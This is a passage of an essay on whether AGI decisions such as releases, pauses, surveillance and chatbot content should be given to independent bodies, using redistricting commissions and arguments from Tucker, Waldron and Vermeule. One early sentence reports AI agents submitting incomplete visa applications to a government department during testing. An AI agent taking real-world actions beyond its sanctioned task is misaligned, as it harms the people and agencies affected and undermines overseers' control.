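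The two cases differ most in timing. Commissions draw new districts "every decade", according to Common Cause's *Unlocking Fair Maps* (2024), so a state has years to recruit commissioners and months to hold hearings. A fixed date, if everyone respects it, also stops a party from redrawing the map whenever that would help it. AGI decisions tend to follow events. For example, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing between May and August 2026. Clayton cited the episode to explain why the Force is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A body that moved at the pace of California's commission would barely have begun work on the June restrictions before they were lifted.

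Independent bodies can act in emergencies. Judges hear urgent warrant applications at night, and central banks can cut interest rates between scheduled meetings. But a part-time panel of citizens could not handle emergencies, so an AGI body would need permanent staff with access to secret information. Alternatively, officials could act first and have someone else review the decision soon afterwards. The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill in Congress, would combine emergency restrictions for imminent catastrophic risk with administrative review and limited court review, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a partisan commentary that criticizes other parts of the bill.

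The table applies the tests to the seven AGI decisions, with district maps for comparison. A "yes" counts in favor of moving the decision to an independent body. The ratings are judgments, and a reasonable reader could disagree with several of them.

| Decision | Direct stake? | Entrenches? | Separable? | Agreed criteria? | On a schedule? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| District maps | Yes: the lines choose the officials' voters | Yes: safe seats survive a swing | Yes: a map is a single, limited task | Partly: equal population, but not fairness | Yes: after each census |
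| Public communication | Yes: the chatbot answers questions about the people who control it | Partly: it can hide facts, but voters have other sources | Yes, for answers about elections and officeholders | Partly: anyone can check facts, but not the choice of topics | No, but a body could set rules in advance |
| Domestic surveillance | Yes, if the targets include opponents | Yes: it can cripple a rival campaign | Partly: political targets, but not ordinary policing | Partly: courts already apply rules on warrants | No: some requests are urgent |
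| Political content rules | Partly: officials gain if companies also change the public's models | Partly, for the same reason | Yes: the rules are one part of purchasing | No: people disagree about what is neutral | Yes: at contract renewals |
| Release | Rarely: officials gain or lose through voters' reactions | Rarely | Partly: testing, but not the final choice | No: the science is unsettled | No: companies choose launch dates |
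| Access | Partly: officials can favor allies or themselves | Yes, if officials keep the strongest systems to themselves | Partly: officials' own use, but not access for foreign partners | Partly: equal access for rival branches of government is a simple rule | No: it comes up with each new model |
| Computing power | Partly: officials can reward swing states or make money | Rarely | Partly: research time, but not chip exports | Partly: scientific merit for research time | Partly: grants, but not export licenses |
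| A pause | Rarely: officials gain or lose through voters' reactions | Rarely, unless officials exempt a project of their own | No: it affects defense, trade and growth | No | No: it would probably follow an incident |

No AGI decision matches district maps on every test. Public communication comes closest, if the body controls only answers about elections, parties and officeholders. For example, the body could require America.gov's chatbot to say who won the 2020 election, while the president would still decide how the chatbot explains tax refunds.

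Surveillance fits the entrenchment part of the case better, but it is harder to separate from ordinary government. The law could require a separate body to approve any use of AI tools against candidates, party staff or journalists, much as a judge approves a search, and leave the police in control of the rest of their work. If the body could approve requests quickly and in secret, it could also handle most genuine counterintelligence cases.

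Access to AI also has to be divided. Whether a bank gets a new model a month before its competitors has little to do with who wins elections, but Forethought worries that senior officials could keep the strongest systems to themselves. It recommends that developers share such capabilities with several independent parties and that governments adopt a rule against using their AI for partisan ends.

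Decisions to release a model or pause development do badly on nearly every test, although many people would call them the most important decisions on the list. Officials may well make them selfishly, but an official who releases a dangerous model to please donors, or delays a pause until after an election, does not usually weaken voters' power to remove him. There may be good reasons to insulate these decisions from electoral politics, such as the need for expertise, but the analogy with redistricting adds very little.

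### Does the argument prove too much?

Incumbents have an electoral stake in almost every policy, so a critic can say that the argument would take almost every policy away from them. Pettit's proposals show how easily the argument spreads, since they extend from electoral boundaries to sentencing and prostitution. He also names addictive drugs as a subject on which a politician can win votes by taking the high moral ground. If an electoral stake is enough to justify taking a decision away from politicians, it is hard to see why he should stop there, since health care, immigration and war also win and lose votes.

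The objection defeats any version of the argument that relies on officials' electoral stake alone, but not one limited to decisions that help officials escape the voters' judgment. Suppose a president approves a new medical AI in October because he expects it to be popular. His wish to please voters gives him a reason to find out what they want. An independent body would lack that reason, so removing the electoral stake here would be a loss.

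AI policy is a fair test of whether elections do this job, and the results so far are mixed. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He thinks current policy is far from what voters want, and that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash in the 2026 midterms. The new Congress may respond, but that may not be enough to change AI policy, because the president can veto a strong AI bill and overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

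This weakens the case for relying on elections, but it has little to do with incumbents' self-interest. Many popular policies face the same obstacles. Levinson and Sachs cite an estimate by the political scientist Martin Gilens that a policy change supported by three-quarters of Americans has a 39 percent chance of becoming law. If slow correction justified an independent body, the argument would again apply to most of what government does, and the critic's objection would hold.

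### Does entrenchment draw a usable line?

The reply to the critic works only if people can tell entrenchment from ordinary politics, and Levinson and Sachs doubt that they can. They define entrenchment broadly, as making political change harder than it otherwise would or should be. Lawyers usually look for it in formal rules, such as district lines or a statute that forbids its own repeal. Levinson and Sachs argue that ordinary legislation can have the same effect.

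Their leading example is a law that Wisconsin's Republican legislature passed in 2011. It sharply restricted collective bargaining by public employees, which weakened unions that usually helped Democrats with money and volunteers, but it exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. The law gave the legislature some of the benefits of a gerrymander without changing district lines. The leader of the state senate said openly that without the unions' money, President Obama would have a "much more difficult time getting elected".

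By the same reasoning, almost any AI policy could count as entrenchment. Light regulation leaves AI companies with more money, which their executives can spend on candidates who favor light regulation. Strict regulation might help candidates on the other side, since Anthropic has given heavily to a network that wants stricter rules. Even doing nothing benefits one group of donors. Levinson and Sachs find the same difficulty in labor law, where any change, or no change, helps one party's supporters.

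The category is much narrower if it includes only entrenched politicians and not entrenched policies. Franklin Roosevelt designed Social Security so that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it, and the program did create millions of beneficiaries who defend it. But voters who wanted to keep their pensions could still vote against Roosevelt. A subsidy for data centers might likewise become impossible to repeal once enough towns depend on it, without making any particular senator safe. Levinson and Sachs treat both kinds of entrenchment as parts of a larger problem, because a party that stays in office can also protect its policies. The argument for redistricting commissions is narrower because it concerns only the voters' power to remove people, so it isn't an objection to durable programs.

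The Wisconsin law remains a problem because it helped protect officeholders, but it also governed how public employees bargained over pay. An independent body could not take it over without taking over much of labor policy. Levinson and Sachs make a related point about courts, which could block such a law only by also blocking a policy that voters might want. An independent body should therefore take over decisions that both entrench officials and can be separated from general policy. Decisions that entrench officials but can't be separated need some other remedy.

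Persuasion is harder to classify. Levinson and Sachs take voters' preferences as given, however they were formed, and define entrenchment only as obstacles to carrying them out. By that definition, a government chatbot that talked people into admiring the president would not entrench him, because the election would still produce the result they wanted. Many readers will find this hard to accept when the state owns the chatbot and people need it to claim their benefits. But a definition broad enough to include all official persuasion would also include press conferences and vaccine posters.

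A reasonable compromise is to count falsehoods and omissions about elections and officeholders' own records. Voters need those facts to decide whom to remove, and an official who controls them can stay in office by misleading voters. Outsiders can also check this part of a chatbot's work most easily. The compromise leaves out a lot, because a chatbot can be persuasive while saying only true things.

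Levinson and Sachs are thinking mostly of judges, who would have to work out the purpose and effects of one law at a time. A legislature that assigns decisions in advance has an easier job. It can list the powers that would be dangerous in the hands of a president who wanted to entrench himself, without having to prove that any president did. But the legislators who vote on the list will know which party holds the White House, so partisan interest could still shape it.

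Officials may also seek the same advantage through the decisions they still control. Levinson and Sachs expect politicians who cannot entrench themselves through formal rules to try harder to do so through ordinary policy, making that policy worse. A president who lost control of the government's chatbot could press private developers for friendlier answers, using contracts or export licenses as leverage. The public would then get slanted answers and a worse export policy. Taking one decision away from officials could therefore do more harm than good if they could easily get the same benefit through another.

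### An example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers and arbitrary units of harm illustrates how much the expected loss depends on whether voters can correct a mistake. Expected loss is the chance of a bad decision, times the harm it does, times the chance that it goes uncorrected.

Suppose elected officials decide an ordinary policy badly half the time, each bad decision does 10 units of harm, and one in five goes uncorrected. Their expected loss is 0.5 × 10 × 0.2 = 1.0. An independent body has less to gain, so it decides badly only a fifth of the time, but 70 percent of its bad decisions go uncorrected because voters cannot remove its members. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 10 × 0.7 = 1.4.

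*Politics and Redistricting*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, gives some support to the assumption that an independent body's mistakes last longer. It argues that voters can remove lawmakers but not commissioners, and that the public, the courts and the press watch legislators more closely because their self-interest is obvious. The point about removal is a weak defense of letting legislators draw maps, because a gerrymander protects the people who drew it, but it is a much stronger defense of letting them decide ordinary policy.

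| Case | Chance of a bad decision | Harm | Chance it goes uncorrected | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary policy, elected officials | 0.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary policy, independent body | 0.2 | 10 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Entrenching decision, elected officials | 0.5 | 10 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Entrenching decision, independent body | 0.2 | 10 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Independent body that also runs the AGI | 0.2 | 40 | 0.7 | 5.6 |

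In the ordinary case, the independent body makes fewer than half as many mistakes as elected officials and still does worse. This illustrates the reply to the critic, which was that biased officials can still be the better choice if voters can correct them. But elected control loses its advantage once more than 28 percent of officials' bad decisions go uncorrected. Given the obstacles that Wiblin describes, AI policy may already have passed that point.

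With an entrenching decision, the only change for the elected officials is that 90 percent of their bad decisions go uncorrected, which raises their expected loss from 1.0 to 4.5. They still decide badly 50 percent of the time. The body's expected loss stays at 1.4. Under these assumptions, the body could decide badly 64 percent of the time and still have a slightly smaller expected loss than the officials.

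The last row covers the case where the body runs the AGI as well as deciding how others may use it. Its mistakes are no more frequent, but each does 40 units of harm instead of 10, since a body that operates the strongest AI can do more damage than one that only writes rules for it. Its expected loss rises to 5.6, compared with 4.5 for elected officials who take an entrenching decision. The two losses are equal when the body's harm per mistake is about 32 units. Forethought has a similar worry about concentration, and advises governments to avoid a single centralized AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

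That comparison does not show that the president should run the AGI instead. The figure of 4.5 is for officials who decide about AGI without operating it. If they also operated it, and the harm rose to 40 for them too, their expected loss would be 0.5 × 40 × 0.9 = 18. The example therefore supports separating the power to oversee AGI from the power to run it, whoever holds each.

Some decisions cannot be corrected. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can copy them and nobody can recall them. If no bad decision can be corrected, the expected losses are 0.5 × 10 × 1 = 5 for elected officials and 0.2 × 10 × 1 = 2 for the independent body. The body now does better even without any entrenchment, but this supports insulating release decisions only if the body does make fewer mistakes. With district maps, that assumption is plausible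 because legislators have a lot to gain. With a model release, officials usually have less to gain directly, so most of the difference would have to come from expertise. Nguyen and colleagues give reason to doubt that anyone has enough of it yet.

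## Can an unelected body legitimately make value-laden choices?

The usual answer is no, because elected politicians should choose a society's goals and unelected experts should only work out how to reach them. Under this rule, scientists can decide whether a vaccine works, but only politicians can decide whether to make it compulsory. Redistricting commissions fit the rule badly, because they have to decide what counts as fair representation, and expertise cannot settle that. If the rule has no exceptions, politicians should also decide how much risk from AGI is acceptable, even if they stand to gain a lot from the answer.

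### Tucker's conditions

A former deputy governor of the Bank of England has worked out the rule in detail. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, would let a legislature insulate a body from politics only under three conditions:

- The public broadly agrees on what the body is for.
- Governments find it hard to make promises on the subject that people believe, as with low inflation.
- The body would not have to make big choices about who gets what, or about basic values.

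In his view, the public agrees that it wants financial stability but doesn't agree on what it wants from environmental policy. Tax and social security involve too many choices about who gets what for an unelected body to run them legitimately.

In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker explains that expertise is not one of the conditions for delegation because experts can publish their advice and leave the decision to a politician. The difficulty of making believable promises is not enough either, because it affects every part of government, and a legislature that delegated every such decision would have little left to do. The condition about values therefore keeps most political decisions with elected officials.

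Tucker also wants the legislature to set a clear objective after public debate, so that people can tell whether the body is meeting it. A vague objective lets politicians change policy by changing the body's members. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission must protect investors, keep markets fair and help companies raise capital, but has no instructions on how to weigh these aims. In 2018 Tucker pointed out that its chair, a Trump appointee, planned to put more emphasis on raising capital. *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book in The American Interest, adds that when Congress delegates a conflict it hasn't resolved, it only moves the conflict elsewhere and damages the legitimacy of better-justified delegations.

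Some of Tucker's arguments are more favorable to redistricting commissions. He accepts that a body may need insulation to judge disputes fairly, but denies that this can justify giving it the power to write rules. He also argues that an elected government should not control the money supply, because it could use inflation as a tax that the legislature never approved. This argument is close to *nemo iudex* because it depends on how a government could benefit itself, not on central bankers' expertise.

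### What politicians and bureaucrats work for

*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), by the economists Alesina and Tabellini, uses a mathematical model to compare politicians with bureaucrats. In the model, the politician wants to win re-election, so he has to satisfy the voters but gains nothing by doing better than that. The bureaucrat wants to look talented because her career depends on it. The closest real example is a central bank governor. For both, results depend on ability, effort and luck, and outsiders see only the results.

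Let V be the variance of ability, which is high if people differ a lot in how well they would do the job, and let N be the variance of luck. Each policymaker works until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in. In a simplified version of the model, the reward for a little more effort is:

- V / (V + N) for the bureaucrat
- 1 / √(2π(V + N)) for the politician

When ability varies a lot, a good outcome is strong evidence of talent, so the bureaucrat has more reason to work. The politician has less reason to work, because his re-election depends more on his ability. The table shows their efforts for three invented values of V, with N set at 1 and a cost of effort equal to half its square.

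| Job | V | Politician's effort | Bureaucrat's effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy: most people would do it about equally well | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Moderately hard | 1 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Very hard: ability varies widely | 4 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

So far the model supports the usual rule, since ability probably varies more in technical jobs. The result is more surprising when the job is to divide something among voters, because an incumbent can then do a worse job and still win. Suppose three voters expect a cake of 12 slices. The incumbent needs only two votes, so he gives half the cake to each of two voters and nothing to the third. A challenger would do the same, but nobody knows whom he would favor, so each voter expects 4 slices from him. As long as the incumbent produces more than 8 slices, his two supporters get more than 4 each and do better by keeping him.

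A bureaucrat told to divide the cake equally has no such advantage, and she works as hard as before because outsiders judge her by the size of the cake. Voters who did not know which group they would end up in would prefer her if they could define a fair division in advance and trust her to follow it. Without a definition, cautious voters may be safer with the politician, who at least has to give a share to a majority. In either case, politicians would rather divide the cake themselves, because doing so helps them stay in office.

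There is some evidence for this part of the model. In India, an independent commission and one that included politicians both distributed money to the states. Alesina and Tabellini cite a study by Stuti Khemani which found that the independent commission came closer to the stated aims of equity. Enikolopov (2010) found in *Politicians, Bureaucrats and Targeted Redistribution* that US local governments with elected chief executives have more full-time employees than those with appointed ones, and that the gap grows in election years. This suggests that elected executives hand out jobs for votes, although places that elect their executives may differ in other ways.

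The model casts doubt on Tucker's objection to delegating choices about who gets what. In the model, whether a task involves values matters less than whether someone can state those values in advance. But the voters decide that equal shares are fair, and the bureaucrat only carries out their decision. An earlier version, Alesina and Tabellini (2004), also lists conditions under which politicians do better, including uncertainty about what the public will want later and a need to compensate losers. A long pause in AI development would probably meet both.

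### Three fair maps of one state

A fair district map is harder to define than a fair division of cake. An invented state has 100 voters in five districts of 20. The City Party has 55 supporters and the Country Party has 45. Forty voters live in the city, where the City Party leads 35 to 5. The other sixty live in the surrounding countryside, where the Country Party leads 40 to 20.

One possible map has two city districts and three rural ones. The districts are compact and keep communities together. The City Party wins its two districts by 18 to 2 and 17 to 3 but loses all three rural districts, so it gets 40 percent of the seats with 55 percent of the vote.

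Another map has five wedge-shaped districts running outward from the city center, each with 8 city voters and 12 rural ones. The City Party wins all five by 11 votes to 9. Every seat is competitive, and the party would lose all five if two of its voters in each district changed sides.

A map with nearly proportional results is possible too, but it splits the city among three districts, each of which the City Party wins 14 to 6.

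| Map | Main advantage | Main drawback | City Party seats | Country Party seats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City and countryside separate | Compact districts and whole communities | The majority party loses | 2 | 3 |
| Five wedges | Every seat is competitive | 45 percent of voters get no seats | 5 | 0 |
| City split three ways | Seats roughly match votes | Divided city and no close races | 3 | 2 |

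An honest person with no interest in either party could defend at least the two maps that give both parties some seats. Real states also rank the goals differently. California's criteria favor whole communities and do not mention competitive seats or proportional results, so they point to the first map. Michigan's voters told their commission not to give any party a disproportionate advantage, and ranked this above keeping cities whole. Arizona's constitution favors competitive districts where they would do no significant harm to its other goals.

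Philosophers have not settled the question either. Kolodny (2019), in *What, If Anything, Is Wrong with Gerrymandering?*, finds most of the usual standards hard to defend. One complaint is that gerrymandering gives some people's votes less influence. But if districts are equal in size and every pattern of votes is equally likely, each voter has the same chance of casting the deciding vote under any map. Another complaint is that a party can win a majority of seats with a minority of votes. Kolodny replies that such a map favors whoever won the earlier elections, as many rules that protect the status quo do. This reply seems too generous, because those winners drew the map to get that advantage, but it shows how little people can take for granted about fairness.

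### Are commissions an exception to the rule?

Redistricting commissions appear to fail Tucker's conditions, because the public does not agree on what a fair map is and every map distributes political power. Anyone who applies the conditions strictly should either want to abolish the commissions or explain why they are different.

One difference is that California's commissioners do not choose most of the values. They follow the voters' ranking of criteria, like the bureaucrat told to divide the cake equally. The ranking still leaves them some discretion. For instance, they have to decide whether a neighborhood that straddles a city line is one community of interest or two.

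This remaining discretion is easier to accept because the case for leaving value choices to politicians depends on voters being able to remove them, and politicians who draw their own districts become harder to remove. An exception for redistricting commissions is therefore consistent with the reason for the rule, and it does not show that the rule is wrong for taxes or vaccines.

Legislators' conflict of interest in redistricting shows that they should not choose which values guide the maps, but it takes a further argument to show that a commission should choose them instead. Voters could rank the criteria for drawing districts in a referendum, as California's voters did, or adopt proportional representation, which makes district lines matter much less.

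In *How Independent is Too Independent?*, Torchinsky and Polio object to leaving even district maps to commissioners whom voters cannot remove. They are more comfortable with commissions like Arkansas's, whose members are the governor, the secretary of state and the attorney general. Voters can remove these officials, but each belongs to a party that gains or loses from the map. Reformers who want commissioners with no stake in elections usually have to give up some accountability.

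### Waldron on equal votes

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives one of the strongest arguments for leaving value choices to elected legislatures. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) imagines a citizen who has to obey a decision she reasonably believes is wrong, can't be persuaded otherwise, and asks why she should put up with it. Legislators can answer that people disagree, that someone has to decide, and that her vote counted as much as anyone else's in choosing the people who did. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes an earlier book in which Waldron calls majority decision "a respectful procedure" because it gives each person's vote equal weight.

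A commission cannot give the citizen this answer. Commissioners also vote when they disagree, with 14 votes instead of millions, so if its defenders think counting votes is a crude way to settle a moral question, that objection applies to the commission too.

Waldron also doubts that unelected bodies reason better about values. He compares the 1966 House of Commons debate on a bill to liberalize abortion with the US Supreme Court's 1973 abortion opinion, *Roe v. Wade*. In the debate, which fills about a hundred pages, members on both sides discussed the status of the fetus and the situation of pregnant women, and even those about to lose praised how others had listened to them. The Court's opinion is about fifty pages long, but Waldron finds only a few paragraphs on the moral questions. He thinks judges worry about whether they have the authority to decide, so they write mostly about texts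 and precedents. An AGI commission that had to defend its decisions in court would probably do the same.

The abortion debate is not typical of legislatures, however. Members of the Commons had a free vote, and none of their seats depended on the result. When Labour stood to lose seats from new constituency boundaries in 1969, its members voted the boundaries down at the Home Secretary's request.

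Waldron limits his argument to legislatures in reasonable working order. *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review* (Hutchinson, 2009) quotes him as writing about democracies "whose main problem is not that their legislative institutions are dysfunctional". A legislature whose majority can lose the popular vote and stay in power is arguably dysfunctional, so a person could agree with Waldron that legislatures should decide abortion and still want a commission to draw district maps. That exception does not cover a pause in AI development, because people would disagree about a pause even in a healthy democracy.

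He also thinks that people invoke *nemo iudex* too easily, because someone always has the last word and that person is in some sense a judge in their own cause. This is a good objection to letting an independent body decide the extent of its own powers. It is weaker against a commission with a limited task, because the maxim then requires only that someone with less to gain make the decision.

*In Defense of Judicial Review* replies more generally that opponents of judicial review also have to show that the loss of an equal say outweighs any improvement in results. For district maps, there is some evidence of improvement, including McCartan and colleagues' estimate that an independent commission removes about half a seat of partisan advantage. No independent AGI body has a track record that could provide similar evidence.

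### Urbinati and Lafont on parties and deference

The political theorist Nadia Urbinati calls reforms "unpolitical" when they try to improve democracy by replacing partisan conflict with impartial judgment. She thinks such reforms wrongly treat political judgment as if it were a judge's. A judge applies a standard to a case and reaches a verdict, whereas parties offer competing views of what would be good for the whole country, and the losers can keep arguing and win next time. A party that campaigned for a pause in AI development and lost could try again at the next election, but if a commission rejected the pause, the party could submit comments and wait. Citizens would keep some power to object to policies but lose much of their power to initiate them.

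This is a serious objection to a commission on sentencing or AGI risk, but a weaker one to a commission that draws districts, because gerrymandering is itself a way of avoiding partisan competition. Urbinati also writes that democrats have to maintain a balance between candidates so that they can compete fairly. A legislature that draws its own districts has a strong incentive to upset that balance.

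Cristina Lafont is concerned about what she calls blind deference, in which people have to accept the decisions of someone over whom they have no control. A patient who trusts a doctor can still find another one, and voters can replace a representative, so their deference is not blind. In Lafont's view, citizens who defer blindly on political questions no longer govern themselves.

Choosing impartial people does not solve this problem. Of two equally honest commissioners, one might accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster to speed up cancer research and the other might refuse. A citizen cannot know whether the commissioner who decides for her shares her view, and she can do nothing about it if he doesn't. Choosing the members by lot would not help either. Lafont and Urbinati argue against government by lottery in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024).

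Lafont accepts some unelected institutions. She defends courts' power to review laws because citizens can use it to force a public debate about their rights.

Nixon (2026) argues in *The Unaccountability Trap in Government* that Americans elect less serious politicians partly because unelected officials make so many important decisions. She suggests that some elections might have turned out very differently if voters had known that the winner would control interest rates. Nobody has tested this, and the history of district maps gives it little support. Most state legislatures have always drawn the maps, but voters have seldom chosen legislators for their skill or fairness at it. The argument may apply better to a pause in AI development. A pause would affect people's jobs and savings, so voters would have good reason to ask candidates about it if the winner could order one.

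### How far Pettit's replies go

Pettit would dispute Waldron's premise that a citizen is entitled above all to an equal share in a collective will. If democracy instead means government by shared considerations, she may have good reason to accept an impartial umpire.

But Pettit does not count demands based on "an ideal or cause that is not shared by all" as public considerations. The considerations that remain, such as equal population and the idea that no party should have a special privilege, may be enough for drawing district maps. For a pause, the exclusion could remove much of what people care about. Some believe on religious grounds that humans should not create artificial minds, and others believe that distant future generations matter as much as people alive now. Without them, the other considerations may not settle how much risk to take, and people with these convictions are unlikely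 to accept an umpire who has to ignore them.

Pettit could answer Lafont by pointing out that parliament keeps its "hands-off" control over the commission and that citizens can challenge what it does. The strength of this answer depends on the country. Tucker contrasts Britain, where Parliament can legislate easily, with the United States, where laws are hard to pass and hard to repeal. Because an American commission could outlast a majority that wanted to abolish it, particularly if one party had enough votes to block repeal, Lafont could reasonably call deference to it nearly blind.

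His best reply to Urbinati is that a boundary commission protects competition between parties without trying to replace it. That reply does not cover his proposed commissions on sentencing and prostitution, because they would take contested moral questions away from the parties.

### Choosing, applying and policing

These arguments have different force depending on what an independent body does. Three jobs are worth separating, though none of the authors above divides them in quite this way:

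- Choosing values. Someone has to decide, for example, whether whole communities matter more than competitive seats.
- Applying values that voters or legislators have set. A commission does this when it draws a map that follows a given ranking of criteria.
- Policing self-serving departures from those values. A court does this when it strikes down a map that legislators drew to protect themselves.

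In Florida, the legislature draws the electoral maps and the courts police them. Torchinsky and Polio note that the state's constitution forbids the legislature to draw districts that "favor or disfavor a political party or an incumbent". In 2015 the state's supreme court ordered the legislature to redraw eight congressional districts for breaking this rule. The court did not have to decide which of the many permissible maps was best. But the rule offers limited protection, since Florida was among the states that redrew their congressional maps before the 2026 election.

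Kolodny's account of corruption helps explain how someone can police a decision without first settling what is fair. An official acts corruptly, he suggests, when she uses her office for a reason that does not serve the values that justify the office. A legislator who draws a map just to keep her job is corrupt in this sense, even if a random procedure could have produced the same map. A court that knows her reason can therefore condemn her without knowing what the ideal map looks like.

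But reasons are often mixed. Kolodny quotes David Lewis, a North Carolina legislator who defended his map by saying, "I think electing Republicans is better than electing Democrats." If Lewis meant it, he was pursuing what he thought was good policy, and Kolodny finds it hard to call that corrupt. *Nemo iudex* is more useful here, because a law can bar Lewis from drawing the map without anyone deciding whether he was sincere.

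Policing is therefore the easiest of these jobs to justify giving to an unelected body. It resembles judging disputes fairly, which Tucker lets insulated bodies do, and it protects the competition that Urbinati values. Applying values is legitimate if the instructions are clear enough for outsiders to check the result. Choosing values is the hardest to justify, because the citizen who asks Waldron's question gets no good answer. The difference between choosing and applying values can be a matter of degree. If Congress told an agency only to make AI "safe and beneficial", the agency would have to choose nearly all the values itself.

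### Political content in models the state buys

Trump's order requires the AI models that the federal government buys to be neutral, which could mean several things. Asked whether to raise the minimum wage, a neutral model might decline to answer, give the best arguments on each side, or report what most economists think and leave the question of values open. Each approach has reasonable defenders and would disappoint some people. Congress should choose among them after a public debate, because the choice is about values and voters can remove members who choose badly.

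Once Congress had set a standard, an independent office could apply it. If Congress required AI models to treat the parties equally, for example, the office could ask a model hundreds of pairs of questions that differ only in the party or politician named, and publish the differences in its answers. The office would still need to use judgment, because two politicians with different records do not deserve identical answers.

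To police self-interest, the independent office would have to examine how officials use their purchasing power. Suppose the government told a company to soften its model's criticism of the president but accepted equally harsh answers about his predecessor. That would be evidence of self-interest but not proof, because the criticism of the president might have been false. The office would therefore need to see both the model's answers and the officials' written reasons for the request.

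The weak point is that members of Congress also have an interest in what these models say about politics, so a majority could define neutrality to suit its own side. Pettit's condition that all sides accept the guidelines in advance would help, but the parties might never agree. If they didn't, Congress could fall back on a rule that covers only facts about elections and officeholders, which would at least avoid creating an official judge of political opinion. No published source appears to propose this exact division of work.

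### A pause in development

A pause would fail two of Tucker's conditions. It would require a big choice about values, weighing a possible disaster against slower medical research and lower incomes, and the public has not clearly settled that question. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development, which suggests broad support for caution but not necessarily for a halt. The condition about believable promises is easier to meet, because a government that promised to stop at a certain danger level might back out when it reached that level.

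Elected officials should therefore choose when a pause is justified. Congress could set a trigger in advance, such as a model's ability to carry out a specified attack without human help, and an independent body could decide whether a model had reached it. Britain divides monetary policy in much the same way. The government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it.

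The division is less clean for AI because tests of dangerous abilities are uncertain, and someone has to decide how sure is sure enough. That is partly a value judgment, because it depends on how bad each mistake would be. If missing a real danger would be k times as bad as pausing unnecessarily, the body should pause whenever the chance of danger is above 1 / (k + 1). This threshold is 5 percent if k is 19 and 20 percent if k is 4, so experts who agreed that the chance was 10 percent would pause in the first case and carry on in the second. Unless Congress set the threshold itself, the body would be choosing values while appearing only to apply them.

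Events could also go beyond what Congress had planned for. Tucker wants elected politicians to say beforehand what happens when an independent body could contain a disaster but has reached the limit of its powers, and suggests they could extend those powers temporarily. If the body used such an extension to pause AI development, the rule for ending the pause would matter a great deal in the United States, because Congress is so often deadlocked. Deadlock would let development restart if the pause lapsed unless Congress renewed it, but could prolong the pause for years if it continued until Congress ended it. Congress would have to choose between these defaults before an emergency.

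An independent body has a clearer claim to police a pause than to order one. Without judging whether the pause was wise, it could check whether the government had exempted its own project or enforced the limits more strictly against a critic's company than against a donor's. It would be harder to catch an official who delayed a pause until after an election, because there would be no order to inspect. But if the law required testers to publish their findings as soon as a model crossed the threshold, voters would know that she had waited.

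## Would an independent AGI body be impartial, and could it stay independent?

A body that checked whether the president had exempted his own AI project from a pause would need members with little to gain from the answer. It would also have to survive a president who disliked its findings. In his critique of *nemo iudex*, the principle that no one should judge their own case, the constitutional lawyer Adrian Vermeule gives reasons to doubt that such a body would meet either condition.

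### Vermeule's case against the maxim

In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, Vermeule (2012) calls the maxim that no one should judge their own case a "misleading half-truth". Public law often breaks it. Members of Congress vote on their own salaries, federal judges hear lawsuits about judges' pay, and many agencies decide cases that they brought themselves, under rules that they wrote. Vermeule thinks there are often good reasons for this. Sometimes no impartial decision-maker exists, so someone will be judging their own case whatever the law says. In other cases one exists, but using it would sacrifice too much expertise, independence or "energy" (roughly, the willingness to act).

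An impartial decision-maker can be impossible even in theory, as in Waldron's point about whoever has the last word. Vermeule finds the same point in an 1816 opinion by Justice Joseph Story, who defended the federal courts' power to overrule state courts. If federal courts did not judge the extent of their own authority, state courts would judge the extent of theirs. An AGI body would run into the same difficulty as soon as someone asked what counted as AGI. If the body decided, it could extend its powers to any software it wanted to control. If the White House decided, it could define its own projects out of the body's reach. (Vermeule was not writing about AI, so this and the other applications to AGI are inferences from his argument.)

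The obstacle with district maps is practical. An impartial person could draw them, but politicians usually create the commission. Vermeule relays the argument that they will rig its membership and powers, and adds that they can undo its independence if they dislike its maps. His example is the governor's removal of the Arizona commission's chair in 2011, which is weaker evidence than he suggests because the state supreme court soon reinstated her. He is more persuasive that the threat of removal can influence commissioners even if no governor carries it out. They may draw a cautious map to keep their positions, and a count of removals would not show this.

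He is also skeptical of independent agencies. He cites research by Neal Devins and David Lewis suggesting that presidents typically control policy by the end of their first term, even at agencies whose members they cannot dismiss at will. One reason is that by then they have appointed members whose views they know.

Some of Vermeule's examples of drawbacks come from the Constitutional Convention of 1787. James Madison thought it indecent for members of Congress to set their own pay, but he also thought that being paid by the states would make them dependent on the states. Alexander Hamilton agreed about the states: "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." The Convention let Congress set its own salaries. It also let the president pardon traitors, even though they might be his own agents. Hamilton later defended this by arguing that a quick pardon could end a rebellion while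 Congress was still assembling.

Vermeule ends with rules of thumb for institutional designers. They should ask what another precaution would add to the existing ones, aim for a reasonable amount of each value instead of the greatest possible impartiality, and look for other protections before moving a decision to someone else. For example, the Constitutional Convention worried that a majority in Congress would expel its opponents, so it required a two-thirds vote but still left expulsion to each chamber.

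These rules favor a small AGI body over a large one. Nobody outside the president's control now checks what America.gov publishes about elections, so even a modest office could help a lot. It would help less with decisions about releasing a model, where officials seldom gain directly and delay can be expensive.

Vermeule's argument refutes the view that the maxim against judging one's own case is enough to settle who should decide, but it does not refute the more modest claim that someone with less to gain should decide. He recommends comparing the biases of all the available decision-makers, and an AGI body would have several of its own.

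### What the members would want

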